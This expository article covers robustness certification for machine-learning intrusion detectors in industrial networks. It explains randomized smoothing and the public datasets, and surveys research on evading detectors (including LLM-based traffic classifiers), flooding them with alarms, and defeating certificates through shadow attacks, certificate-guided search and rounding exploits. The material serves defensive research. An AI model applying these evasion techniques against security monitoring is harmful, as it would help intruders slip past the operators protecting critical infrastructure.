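# Formal robustness certification for machine-learning intrusion detection in critical infrastructure

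## Learned intrusion detectors in industrial networks and how they are evaded

An intrusion detector is software that reads network traffic or process measurements and raises an alarm when it classifies them as malicious. Operators of power, water and transport systems run such detectors on their operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. Many newer detectors learn from data, and an intruder can reshape traffic so that a learned detector misses it. Formal robustness certification tries to prove, rather than only test, that a machine-learning model's classification of a given input stays the same under any change within a stated set. Such a proof, called a robustness certificate, would rule out evasion by those changes to that input.

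### Signatures and learning

A small OT network, such as one at a water pumping station, has a few controllers that run the pumps and valves, a console for the operators, and an engineering workstation for writing and loading the controllers' programs. The intrusion detector analyzes a copy of the traffic and sends alarms to staff. A detector at the Internet gateway monitors traffic entering and leaving the site but not traffic between the machines inside, so catching an intruder who is already inside requires a sensor on the internal network.

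The older way to detect intrusions is signature matching, which compares traffic with patterns that analysts have written for each known attack, using features such as port numbers, addresses and protocols. Alatwi and Morisset (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, contrast this with anomaly detection, which measures how far traffic departs from a trusted baseline and so may detect attacks that nobody has catalogued. Machine learning can be used for either method, depending on whether the training data include labelled attacks.

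The use of learned intrusion detectors lags well behind research. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, a survey of 89 public datasets, report that only a fraction of network-monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s. The reasons they give include the serious consequences of errors, differences between networks, and a lack of good test data.

### From packets to features

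Suppose an intruder has taken over the engineering workstation at a pumping station and uses it to send commands to the controller that runs the pumps. The commands are well formed and come from a machine whose commands the controller normally accepts, so there may well be no signature that matches them.

*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) divides a learned detector's processing into traffic capture, feature engineering and classification. First a sensor records the packets. Then a program called a flow exporter groups packets that have the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. (A port is a number that identifies a program on a machine.) The result is a flow, one line of numbers that summarises the exchange. A basic record holds about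 a dozen fields, such as start time, duration, packet count, byte count and protocol flags. CICFlowMeter, an exporter that many research datasets rely on, computes around 80. Each number that the detector receives is a feature. In the example, the workstation's flow lasts 40 seconds and contains 120 packets and 10,000 bytes sent towards the controller.

The commands themselves are usually discarded at this stage. Han and colleagues found that most learned detectors ignore packet contents, because inspecting them is slow and encryption often makes it impossible. Such detectors are best at catching attacks that show up in volume or repetition, like scanning and password guessing, and do not cover attacks that depend on specific content. This is a limitation for OT, where a single well-formed command to stop a pump might produce a flow that looks like routine work. These detectors could catch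 it only if the intruder's session differed from ordinary engineering traffic in length, timing or size.

Software rescales every feature before classification, commonly so that its smallest value in the training data becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. Researchers state most robustness results in these normalised units.

### Three kinds of learned detector

The most common design is a supervised classifier. An expert collects flows, labels each one as benign or as a class of attack, and trains a neural network or a set of decision trees to reproduce the labels. The classifier might give the workstation's flow a score of 0.91 for "malicious", which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. Labelling is laborious, and a classifier learns only the classes in its training set.

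Autoencoders can be trained without labels. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrower middle layer. If engineers train it only on benign traffic, it reproduces similar traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so the size of the error serves as an anomaly score. The best-known example is *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018), which processes each packet as it arrives instead of waiting for a flow to finish. For each packet, it computes 115 statistics about recent traffic from the sender and on the connection. These are 23 statistics on packet sizes, counts and delays, each computed over five time windows from a tenth of a second to a minute. Kitsune sorts correlated statistics into small groups, gives each group its own small autoencoder, and passes all their errors to a final autoencoder that produces one overall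 error.

The error is the root mean square difference between the n feature values xᵢ and their reproduced values yᵢ, √(Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²/n). During training, Kitsune stores the largest overall error, φ. Afterwards it raises an alarm whenever the error reaches φβ, where β is a sensitivity setting of at least 1. A higher β gives fewer false alarms and more missed attacks. The method depends on clean training traffic. If the intruder was already using the workstation during training, his sessions are part of what counts as normal.

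A more recent design uses a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The features are written as text ("duration 40 seconds, 120 packets sent, 10,000 bytes sent"), and the model outputs a label, or a small added classifier derives the label from the model's internal values. This makes it harder to define a small change. Going from 120 packets to 121 is a tiny step for a classifier that receives numbers, but for a language model it replaces one string with another, and the model is not guaranteed to treat the two strings as close.

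### Evasion and alarm flooding

Evasion means altering malicious input so that the detector labels it benign. Han and colleagues add the condition that the altered traffic must still carry out the attack. In the example, the commands must still reach the controller and take effect, so the intruder can vary only what surrounds them. The intruder also has to change the features indirectly, by changing packets, and there is no general way to work out which traffic would produce a desired set of features.

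These obstacles have not protected detectors in experiments. Han and colleagues' automated method achieved evasion rates above 97 per cent in half of the cases they tried against Kitsune, even though they assumed the attacker could not inspect the classifier or its outputs. It is less clear how far such results apply to industrial networks. Alatwi and Morisset reviewed 61 papers on adversarial attacks against learned network detectors, but their selection criteria excluded industrial control systems.

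In alarm flooding, the opposite of evasion, the intruder provokes so many false alarms that operators stop responding. More generally, Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, distinguish integrity attacks, which get malicious input accepted as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many false alarms and missed attacks that the system becomes unusable.

Flooding operators with false alarms is a serious threat because detectors already produce many without an attacker's help. Goldschmidt and Chudá consider a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks and mislabels 1 per cent of benign traffic. With one attack for every 100 benign samples, operators receive 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. If attacks are rarer, at one malicious flow per 10,000 benign ones, the same detector produces roughly 100 false alarms for each real one. An intruder who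 can raise the false-alarm rate by even a percentage point or two may not need to evade the detector.

### Measuring the size of a change

Any proof about altered traffic needs a limit on the alteration. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, is the largest change an attacker is assumed to make to each feature, in normalised units. Suppose the intruder alters the workstation's session as follows.

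| Feature | Range in training data | Original flow | Altered flow | Change in normalised units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 0 to 1,000 | 120 | 140 | +0.02 |
| Duration | 0 to 200 s | 40 s | 34 s | −0.03 |
| Bytes sent | 0 to 50,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 | +0.06 |

Two common measures reduce such a change to one number. The L-infinity measure is the largest change to any single feature, here 0.06. The L2 measure is the straight-line distance, here √(0.02² + 0.03² + 0.06²) = √0.0049 = 0.07. A budget of ε = 0.05 per feature would exclude this alteration because the byte count changes by 0.06, while a budget of ε = 0.06 would include it.

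With three features, the L2 and L-infinity distances are nearly equal, but the gap between them can grow with the number of features. If all n features change by ε, the L-infinity distance is ε and the L2 distance is ε√n. For a detector with 80 features, a proof that covers every change up to an L2 distance of 0.07 guarantees only 0.07/√80, or about 0.008, per feature when all the features may change together. L2 and L-infinity figures therefore cannot be compared directly.

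The physical size of a change is also hard to judge in normalised units. A budget of 0.06 on duration means 12 seconds if the longest flow in the training data lasted 200 seconds, but more than seven minutes if the training data included a single two-hour connection.

Han and colleagues describe testing a detector against known attacks as giving an upper bound on its robustness. A successful attack shows a limit to that robustness, but if every attack fails, an untried one may still succeed. A proof gives a lower bound that holds for every change inside the stated set. Han and colleagues considered such proofs more rigorous, but in 2021 they judged them computationally intractable for practical systems.

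### The public datasets and their faults

Experiments on robust traffic detectors often use the public datasets NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2018. None of them comes from an industrial network, and all three have well-documented faults.

NSL-KDD, the oldest of these datasets, appeared in 2009 as a cleaned-up version of KDD Cup 1999, a set of 41 features computed from traffic on an emulated US Air Force base. Goldschmidt and Chudá date that traffic to 1998; Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, trace it to a second recording in 1999. The cleaning removed duplicates and left about 126,000 training records and 22,500 test records, but the traffic still dates from the late 1990s. *ST-GAT* (2026), a paper on a newer detector, lists unrealistic class proportions and the absence of encrypted traffic among the known problems of this family of datasets.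 Goldschmidt and Chudá write that these datasets are no longer recommended for benchmarking, though many recent studies still rely on them.

According to *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), the University of New South Wales released UNSW-NB15 in 2015 to improve on both, partly because the older sets contained few types of attack. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021) reports that it contains 2,540,044 flows, 87.35 per cent of them benign, with 49 features and nine types of attack. Its worst fault is an artefact of the test network. Flood and colleagues found that the protocol and the time-to-live values (a counter that limits how many routers a packet may pass) separate benign from malicious flows with 98 per cent accuracy, although neither has anything to do with how the attacks work. They then built a trivial attack that altered little more than these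 features, and it evaded every model they tried. On the same data, a sophisticated published attack succeeded only 17 per cent of the time against decision trees.

This affects robustness proofs as much as attacks. If benign and malicious flows in the test network happen to be far apart on an irrelevant feature, a detector can give the same classification over a wide range of input changes without having learned anything about intrusions, and its certificates will look better than they should.

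CIC-IDS-2018 is the largest and newest of the three. *ST-GAT* describes ten days of traffic in which 50 machines attacked an organisation of 420 machines and 30 servers. The whole network was virtual, and the dataset contains over 16 million flows and 14 attack types. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) examined errors in this dataset and its 2017 predecessor, and Goldschmidt and Chudá list a repaired version with 63.2 million flows, almost four times the original count. Another weakness is that the attacks fall within narrow time windows, so the timestamp alone can reveal them. Flood and colleagues re-ran a published method for detecting unfamiliar attacks with the timestamp removed. Its F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate, maximum 1) on password-guessing attacks fell from 0.87 to 0.12, and on the repaired data it fell to zero.

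Some attack classes also have very few examples. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) starts from the corrected 2017 dataset and removes duplicates and contradictory labels. Of the 1.7 million remaining flows, 36 belong to infiltration, the class nearest to an intruder working from inside the network, and the study excludes it from its experiments. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) links such flaws to poor performance on operational networks. Flood and colleagues found only that bad design is associated with poor data diversity, unclear labels and vague criteria for generalisation.

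Industrial datasets exist, but they are small. Goldschmidt and Chudá list ICS-Flow, which has about 46,000 flows from two hours and twenty minutes of a simulated bottle-filling factory, and Westermo, which has about 69,000 flows from an hour and a half. Neither covers enough time to show how a plant's traffic differs between a working day and a weekend, or what an engineering workstation normally does during scheduled maintenance.

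## What a robustness certificate proves

Robustness certificates come from several methods, but they all have the same basic form.

### Definitions

Let F be the detector, x the list of feature values it receives, and S(x) a set of altered versions of x. A certificate is a proof that F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in S(x). Researchers usually take S(x) to be all inputs within some distance R of x, called the certified radius, under the L2 or L-infinity norm.

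Each input also has a true radius r*, the distance to the nearest input that receives a different verdict. Computing r* is rarely possible for a large model. A certificate is sound if R never exceeds r*. R may be much smaller than r*, and the detector is then more robust than the certificate proves. A successful attack gives an upper bound on r*, but a failed one is only weak evidence that r* is large. Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, notes that stronger attacks have broken many defences that had passed earlier tests.

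Certified accuracy summarises the certificates over a labelled test set. At radius r, it is the share of test inputs that the detector classifies correctly and certifies with R ≥ r, so it cannot rise as r grows. Suppose a detector classifies 950 of 1,000 test flows correctly. If 700 of the 950 have a certified radius of at least 0.1, and 400 have one of at least 0.3, certified accuracy is 70 per cent at radius 0.1 and 40 per cent at 0.3.

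Some methods analyze a model's internal arithmetic with solvers or bound calculations, which limits them to fairly small models. Randomized smoothing only requires running the model many times, so it works with almost any detector.

### Randomized smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the theorem behind most later work on smoothing. They build a smoothed classifier g from an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier. To classify x, g adds random noise to every feature, runs f on the noisy copy, repeats this many times and returns the most common verdict. The noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) and is drawn independently for each feature, with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ. Formally, g(x) is the verdict c with the highest probability P(f(x + noise) = c).

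Let p be the probability that f gives the winning verdict on a noisy copy of x. For a detector with two verdicts, the theorem states that if p is above one half, g gives the same verdict at every input within L2 distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of that distribution lies. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and about 2.3 for p = 0.99. With more than two verdicts, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the probability of the winning verdict and p_B that of the runner-up. With only two verdicts, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

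The theorem assumes almost nothing about f, which could be a neural network, a set of decision trees or an autoencoder with an alarm threshold. The output of f must not depend on earlier inputs or outputs, however, as *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) points out. A detector that keeps learning from live traffic could violate this condition. The certificate applies only to g, so an operator who certifies g but runs f, perhaps because f is faster, has no guarantee.

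A base classifier trained only on clean data tends to do badly on noisy copies, so p is low and the radius is small. Cohen and colleagues therefore train f on noisy examples. Increasing σ allows larger radii, but the added noise also hides the differences between classes, which lowers accuracy.

### Why the verdict holds

Suppose an intruder shifts the input x by δ. Noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and noisy copies of the shifted input form a cloud of the same shape around x + δ. If the shift is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily, so f's classifications on the first cloud restrict its possible classifications on the second.

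To work out how much, Cohen and colleagues use only the fact that f labels a share p of the first cloud malicious. They consider every classifier that does this and find the one that labels the smallest share of the second cloud malicious. An argument similar to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, shows that this worst classifier labels malicious the points that are most common in the first cloud relative to the second. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio between these frequencies depends only on a point's position along the direction of the shift, δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and labels everything on the near side malicious and everything on the far side benign.

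If a share p of the cloud around x falls on the malicious side, the boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. If the intruder moves the cloud a distance d towards the boundary, the malicious share drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The share reaches one half at d = σΦ⁻¹(p), when the centre of the cloud is on the boundary. At any shorter distance, even the worst classifier still labels most of the cloud malicious.

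The flat-boundary classifier is a possible f, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. Most real classifiers have curved boundaries, and their true radii are often larger than the radius the formula gives.

### Estimating the vote

For a neural network, p has no exact formula, and Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies (they use 100) and note the leading verdict.
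2. Draw N new noisy copies and count the number k that receive this verdict.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p, which is the value at which k or more votes out of N would occur with probability α.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the verdict and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs new copies because measuring the leader's share on the copies that selected it would tend to overstate that share.

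Suppose, with σ = 0.25, N = 10,000 and α = 0.001, that f labels 9,000 of the noisy copies of the engineering workstation's flow from the pumping station malicious. The observed share is then 0.900 and the lower bound about 0.890, which gives R ≈ 0.31. The intruder's altered session was at an L2 distance of 0.07 from the original, well inside this radius. By the formula above, f would still label at least 83 per cent of its noisy copies malicious.

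The error level α is the maximum probability that sampling produces too large a radius. It applies to each certificate separately, so certifying 10,000 flows at α = 0.001 could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Lowering α to one in ten million keeps the chance of any false certificate among the 10,000 below 0.1 per cent. With N = 10,000 samples, this reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.20σ to 2.95σ.

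Running the detector takes far fewer copies than certifying it. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image with 100,000 copies but 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100. With 100 copies the vote is often too close to decide the class, so their classifier abstained on 12 per cent of images, compared with 1 per cent with 10,000 copies.

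An attacker can also exploit abstention inside the certified radius R. Cohen and colleagues warn that a change slightly smaller than R can bring the vote close to even, so that the sampled classifier abstains although the theoretical verdict has not changed. The operator of an intrusion detector has to decide whether an abstention triggers an alarm. If it does, an intruder can flood the staff with alarms, and if it doesn't, he can evade the detector.

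### The sampling ceiling

Suppose all N copies receive the same verdict. If the true probability of that verdict is p, the chance of a unanimous vote is p^N. Setting this equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/N) on p. A unanimous vote gives the highest possible bound, so the certified radius can never exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), however good the model is. At α = 0.001 the limits are as follows.

| Noisy copies N | Bound on p if all agree | Largest possible radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
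|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.9661 | 1.83σ | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

Increasing the number of noisy copies from 200 to 10,000 takes fifty times as much computation and raises the maximum certifiable radius by 75 per cent. Certifying a radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 copies.

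Certified accuracy drops to zero at the ceiling radius even for a perfect detector, which affects how to read published results. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies traffic detectors with N = 200. At that sample size, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, no flow can have a certified radius above 0.46. A certified accuracy of zero at radius 0.5 would therefore result from the sample size and would not measure the detector's robustness.

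### From a radius to a change in every feature

Gaussian smoothing produces an L2 radius, but a perturbation budget ε limits the change in each feature separately. Changing k features by ε each gives a perturbation of L2 length ε√k, so a certificate covers the whole budget only if its radius is larger than ε√k.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the general rule for converting a certificate between distance measures in *Position*, which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. If a certificate has radius r under the Lp measure in d dimensions, and the attacker works under an Lq measure with q larger than p, the certificate guarantees safety only against changes of Lq size up to d^(1/q − 1/p) · r. For p = 2 and q = infinity, the factor is 1/√d.

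This and the sampling ceiling together set a minimum noise level. The table shows the L2 radius needed to cover ε = 0.05 in each of k features, and the smallest σ that could certify that radius at α = 0.001 if every noisy copy were classified the same way.

| Features the intruder can change | L2 radius needed | Smallest σ, N = 200 | Smallest σ, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
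| 10 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 41 (all of NSL-KDD) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 80 (CICFlowMeter) | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 115 (Kitsune) | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

These amounts of noise are large for traffic data. In the pumping-station example, packet counts ranged from 0 to 1,000, so σ = 0.24 is a standard deviation of 240 packets. The workstation's flow had 120 packets, so nearly a third of its noisy copies would have a negative packet count, and f would still have to classify most of them correctly.

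Part of the difficulty is that the ball includes changes larger than the budget allows. Covering a change of 0.05 in each of 80 features at once requires a radius of 0.45, but a ball of that radius also includes a change of 0.45 in a single feature, which is nine times the budget. If the intruder can change only 3 features instead of 80, the necessary radius falls by a factor of five.

This is less of a problem for images. Cohen and colleagues observe that a higher-resolution image shows the same content in more pixels, so it tolerates more noise before the content disappears. Flow records can't be made more detailed in a comparable way.

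### Certified accuracy on image benchmarks

Results on image classifiers show what smoothing can achieve. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet test images at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 12 per cent at a radius of 3.0. (A change of L2 length 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.) In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Sun, Mao and Vechev choose a noise level for each input and use a second smoothed model to certify that this level stays constant nearby. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, they report relative gains of 15.6 per cent at radius 0.5 and 20.0 per cent at radius 0.75 over earlier methods that vary the noise by input, with about 60 per cent more computation than standard smoothing. The highest recent figures come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which reports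 certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.3 per cent at radius 0.5 and 76.1 per cent at radius 3.0, against 69.8 and 29.2 per cent for the best earlier method in its comparison. Those radii are measured in L1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, which allows fewer changes than L2 at the same radius. The method also replaces the model with a locally linear approximation, so its guarantee may be only as strong as the approximation is accurate.

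### Valid certificates for wrong verdicts

A certificate covers one input and the region around it. It doesn't extend to the next flow, to changes outside the region, or to attacks that don't change the input, such as planting a hidden trigger in the training data or stealing the model. It also doesn't prove that the verdict is correct. Voráček and Hein include a correct label in their definition of certified robustness, but this can only be checked on a labelled test set.

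In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues illustrate the problem using a classifier that gives the same verdict everywhere with probability 0.75. Smoothing certifies every input, but the certificates are useless. The problem is worse in intrusion detection because most traffic is benign. On UNSW-NB15, where 87.35 per cent of flows are benign, a detector that labels everything benign has that same certified accuracy at every radius up to the sampling ceiling, yet it never detects an attack. Certified accuracy for an intrusion detector means little unless researchers report it separately for malicious flows.

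On live traffic, the operator sees only the flow as the intruder altered it. Suppose the smoothed detector labels this flow benign with a certified radius of 0.3. Then, barring sampling error, it would also label every flow within 0.3 of it benign. If the intruder altered his traffic by less than 0.3, he gained nothing, because the detector would have missed the unaltered attack too. If he altered it by more, the certificate does not establish whether the detector would have caught the unaltered attack.

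*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) shows that large changes to an input can produce a wrong verdict with a large certified radius. Its "Shadow Attack" does not limit the size of the change and penalises only what a human viewer would notice, such as rough texture or a shift in colour. It searches for an image whose noisy copies nearly all receive the same wrong label. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the attack images had an average certified radius of 0.65, against 0.47 for natural images. The result was less consistent on ImageNet, where attack images had smaller radii than natural ones at σ = 0.5 (0.38 against 0.61) and at σ = 1.0, though the attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels there. The certificates were still correct, because the attack images really were far from any change of verdict.

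*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the certified radius around an adversarial input to measure the strength of an attack, so a large radius is not evidence that an input is genuine. An intruder only has to keep the attack working, not fool a human viewer, and so may be able to make larger changes than an image attacker can.

### Certificates as a guide for attackers

Certificates can also help an attacker search for adversarial examples. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that uses them in two stages. Until the verdict changes, the certificate gives a minimum distance the attacker must move to change it, so he can skip the certified region in a single step. Once the verdict has changed, the new input has its own certificate, and he can move back towards the original by up to its certified radius while keeping the wrong verdict, then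 repeat this to shrink the change further.

They compared it with several existing attacks, including projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that follows the model's gradients towards a different verdict. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the new attack succeeded on 91 per cent of images with a median L2 change of 0.83, compared with 92 per cent and 0.92 for PGD. The gap between the medians was much larger on ImageNet (1.14 against 2.05), but the new attack succeeded on only 63 per cent of images, compared with 82 per cent for PGD. The medians cover only successful attacks, so the two ImageNet medians describe different sets of images.

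The attack never broke a certificate. Every successful change it found was larger than the certified radius, typically by 56 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by more than 100 per cent on ImageNet. These figures also roughly indicate how conservative smoothing is, because the true radius must lie between the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful change.

In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted class. Keeping the radius secret is not enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can recompute it. Many intrusion detectors already meet this condition, since their alarms go to staff and the intruder sees no votes. An intruder with a copy of the detector could still compute every certificate.

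### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Researchers have found several ways that rounding makes certificates false.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for input changes just inside the computed radius that altered the classifier's verdict. They found them for more than half of the inputs to random linear classifiers and up to 15 per cent of the inputs to a neural network certified by bound calculation. The rates were lower, but still above zero, when they also ruled out rounding errors in measuring the size of the change. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably fix this, because the error depends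 on the model and the data. They propose interval arithmetic, which carries an upper and a lower limit through every step.

Smoothing has a different weakness, because rounding in the noisy inputs can make its certificates false. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that checks whether (x − a) + a returns exactly x, for a fixed number a. When x is a noisy copy of a, it passes, because adding the noise to a has already rounded it in a compatible way. Noisy copies of 0 pass only 46 per cent of the time. Smoothing therefore certified a radius of 1.26 around a = 210/255, although the verdict was different at 0, about 0.8 away. The two researchers extended this trick to build a classifier with 100 per cent certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each of which had a counterexample within distance 1.

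They found no substantial difference between the usual certificates and corrected ones on the ordinary image classifiers they tested. They worry more about a dishonest vendor who knows the certifier's test set and builds a model to pass it, as car makers did with diesel emissions. Their correction adds almost no computing time for inputs that take a fixed set of values, such as 8-bit pixels. Continuous features, such as the duration of a flow, would probably need to be rounded to a fixed grid first.

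A proof about a model's mathematical description may also fail for the deployed model, because hardware and software differ in number format and in the order of additions. On parallel processors, the order can change from run to run. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such features of their environment and change their verdicts in response. Every verifier the researchers tested gave wrong results for these networks, and they know of no method that is sound when the order of operations varies at random. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors, as a possible alternative. For an honestly built detector, rounding is likely to matter only at the edge of the certified region. But if a buyer does not trust the supplier, a certificate computed in the supplier's laboratory is weak evidence about the detector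 installed at the plant.

### The argument over security value

In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues conclude from problems like these that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. They accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the certified region. But they object that a deployed system cannot detect whether an input has already been altered, and that people who hear "guaranteed" may drop other protections. They want researchers to report computing requirements in comparable terms, test on data that resemble the intended use, develop certificates for other kinds of change (such as edits to a sequence), and publish code that others can audit.

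The paper also answers two objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none. Cullen and colleagues agree in principle but expect false confidence to cancel the benefit. The second is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who understand their limits. Cullen and colleagues reply that non-specialists will end up relying on the results, so researchers should explain the limits now.

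The argument made by Cullen and colleagues is strongest for live traffic, where nobody knows the correct label and a radius alone reveals little. It is weaker for comparing detectors before purchase. If a test set contains labelled attacks, certified accuracy shows how many of them an intruder could not hide with changes of a given size, which no attack test can establish. Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can make operators careless, but they support this claim with an analogy to privacy guarantees, not with data on how people who use certificates behave.

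## What a guarantee must cover on a real network

A robustness certificate covers a set of feature vectors, so before an operator can write one into a detector's specification, someone has to work out which feature vectors an intruder's packets could produce and which verdicts need protection. The specification also needs limits on false alarms, abstentions and delay, because a detector with excellent certificates can still be unusable.

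### Changing features and changing traffic

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes attacks in the feature space, where the attacker edits a list of numbers, from attacks in the problem space, where the attacker has to produce a real object such as a program or a sequence of packets. A feature mapping turns the object into numbers. For network traffic, this mapping is hard to reverse because many packet sequences give the same flow record and some records match no sequence. For example, a flow with 120 packets and 10,000 bytes can't have a mean packet size of 200 bytes, because 10,000/120 is about 83.

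A real attack must meet four constraints. The attacker can make only certain changes. At a pumping station, for example, an intruder can delay, split or pad the packets that the workstation sends, but can't withdraw packets that the controller has sent. The altered traffic must keep its function, so the commands still have to stop the pumps. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. It must also survive ordinary preprocessing, such as a firewall that drops malformed packets.

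Meeting these constraints also changes other features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. An intruder who splits one command into two packets also adds header bytes, a gap between packets and probably another acknowledgement from the controller. He aims for the feature vector x + δ and gets x + δ + η, where η is the side effect. The constraints determine η, so it may move the detector's score in either direction.

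Two of their theorems bear on certificates. The first is that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that the real constraints impose on the features. So if a certificate covers every feature vector the intruder's traffic could produce, none of that traffic can change the verdict. The certificate must not omit any of these vectors, but it may include impossible ones, which only make the proof harder to obtain. The second theorem is that if the attacker can produce an object for every feature vector within the limits, as he can with the pixels of an image, then every feature-space attack is also a real attack. This is rarely possible with traffic, so a successful attack on feature vectors alone does not prove that an intruder could carry it out.

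Published attacks often violate the constraints on real network traffic. Alatwi and Morisset's review describes IDSGAN, an attack generator whose designers said it preserved the features essential to each attack, although it altered two of them. The review also describes FlowMerge, which keeps features consistent by blending a malicious flow with one from the class the attacker wants to imitate. When the attacker had full knowledge of a neural network, FlowMerge fooled it every time. Training the network on ordinary adversarial examples helped against those examples but not against FlowMerge.

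Han and colleagues get around the one-way mapping with a search. They look for altered traffic t̂ that minimises

C′(E′(t̂)) + λL(t̂, t),

where t is the original traffic, E′ and C′ are the attacker's own copies of the feature extractor and the classifier, L measures how far the traffic has changed, and λ sets the weight on that cost. The search is limited to changes that keep the attack working. The method first finds a feature vector that the copy labels benign, then tries packet changes until the features come close to it.

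Pierazzi and colleagues evaded a malware classifier by transplanting working code from benign Android apps into malicious ones, and each evasive app took only minutes on average to generate. They argue that a cap on feature-space distance matters less for attacks of this kind. The same may be true for a network intruder who has time to wait. He loses little by keeping the workstation's session open for ten minutes instead of 40 seconds, but with a training range of 200 seconds, this changes the normalised duration by 2.8. A useful perturbation budget would start from the attack's practical constraints, such as a deadline for stopping the pumps.

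### Which features an intruder controls

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) divides features by how much control an attacker has over them, assuming the attacker controls the machine at the source of the flow. Directly controllable features depend only on what that machine does. Indirectly controllable features are aggregate statistics that the attacker can influence through sustained behaviour. Uncontrollable features depend on the other machine, the network or the monitoring system. The table shows the division for five datasets, including HIKARI-2021, which contains encrypted traffic, and RT-IoT2022, which contains traffic from Internet-connected devices. "Forward" means from the machine that opened the connection, and "backward" means towards it.

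| Dataset | Directly controllable | Indirectly controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 20, e.g. source bytes | 9, e.g. connections to the same service | 12, e.g. destination bytes |
| UNSW-NB15 | 15, e.g. source packets | 11, e.g. source load, packet rate | 15, e.g. round-trip time |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14, e.g. forward packets | 7, e.g. gaps between packets in the flow | 4, e.g. backward packet length |
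| HIKARI-2021 | 25, e.g. forward packets | 32, e.g. gaps between packets in the flow | 25, e.g. backward packets |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27, e.g. protocol | 32, e.g. active time | 24, e.g. backward gaps |

Certification is easier if the attacker may change each directly controllable feature by up to ε while every other feature keeps its value. On RT-IoT2022, this assumption reduces the L2 radius needed for ε = 0.05 from 0.46 to 0.26.

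Which traffic features an intruder can control depends on his position. From the engineering workstation, he can request the controller's stored program, which raises the backward byte count even though Li's scheme classes backward traffic as uncontrollable. If he holds both the workstation and the controller, he controls traffic in both directions. An operator would need to divide the features into controllable and uncontrollable separately for each position an intruder might plausibly reach.

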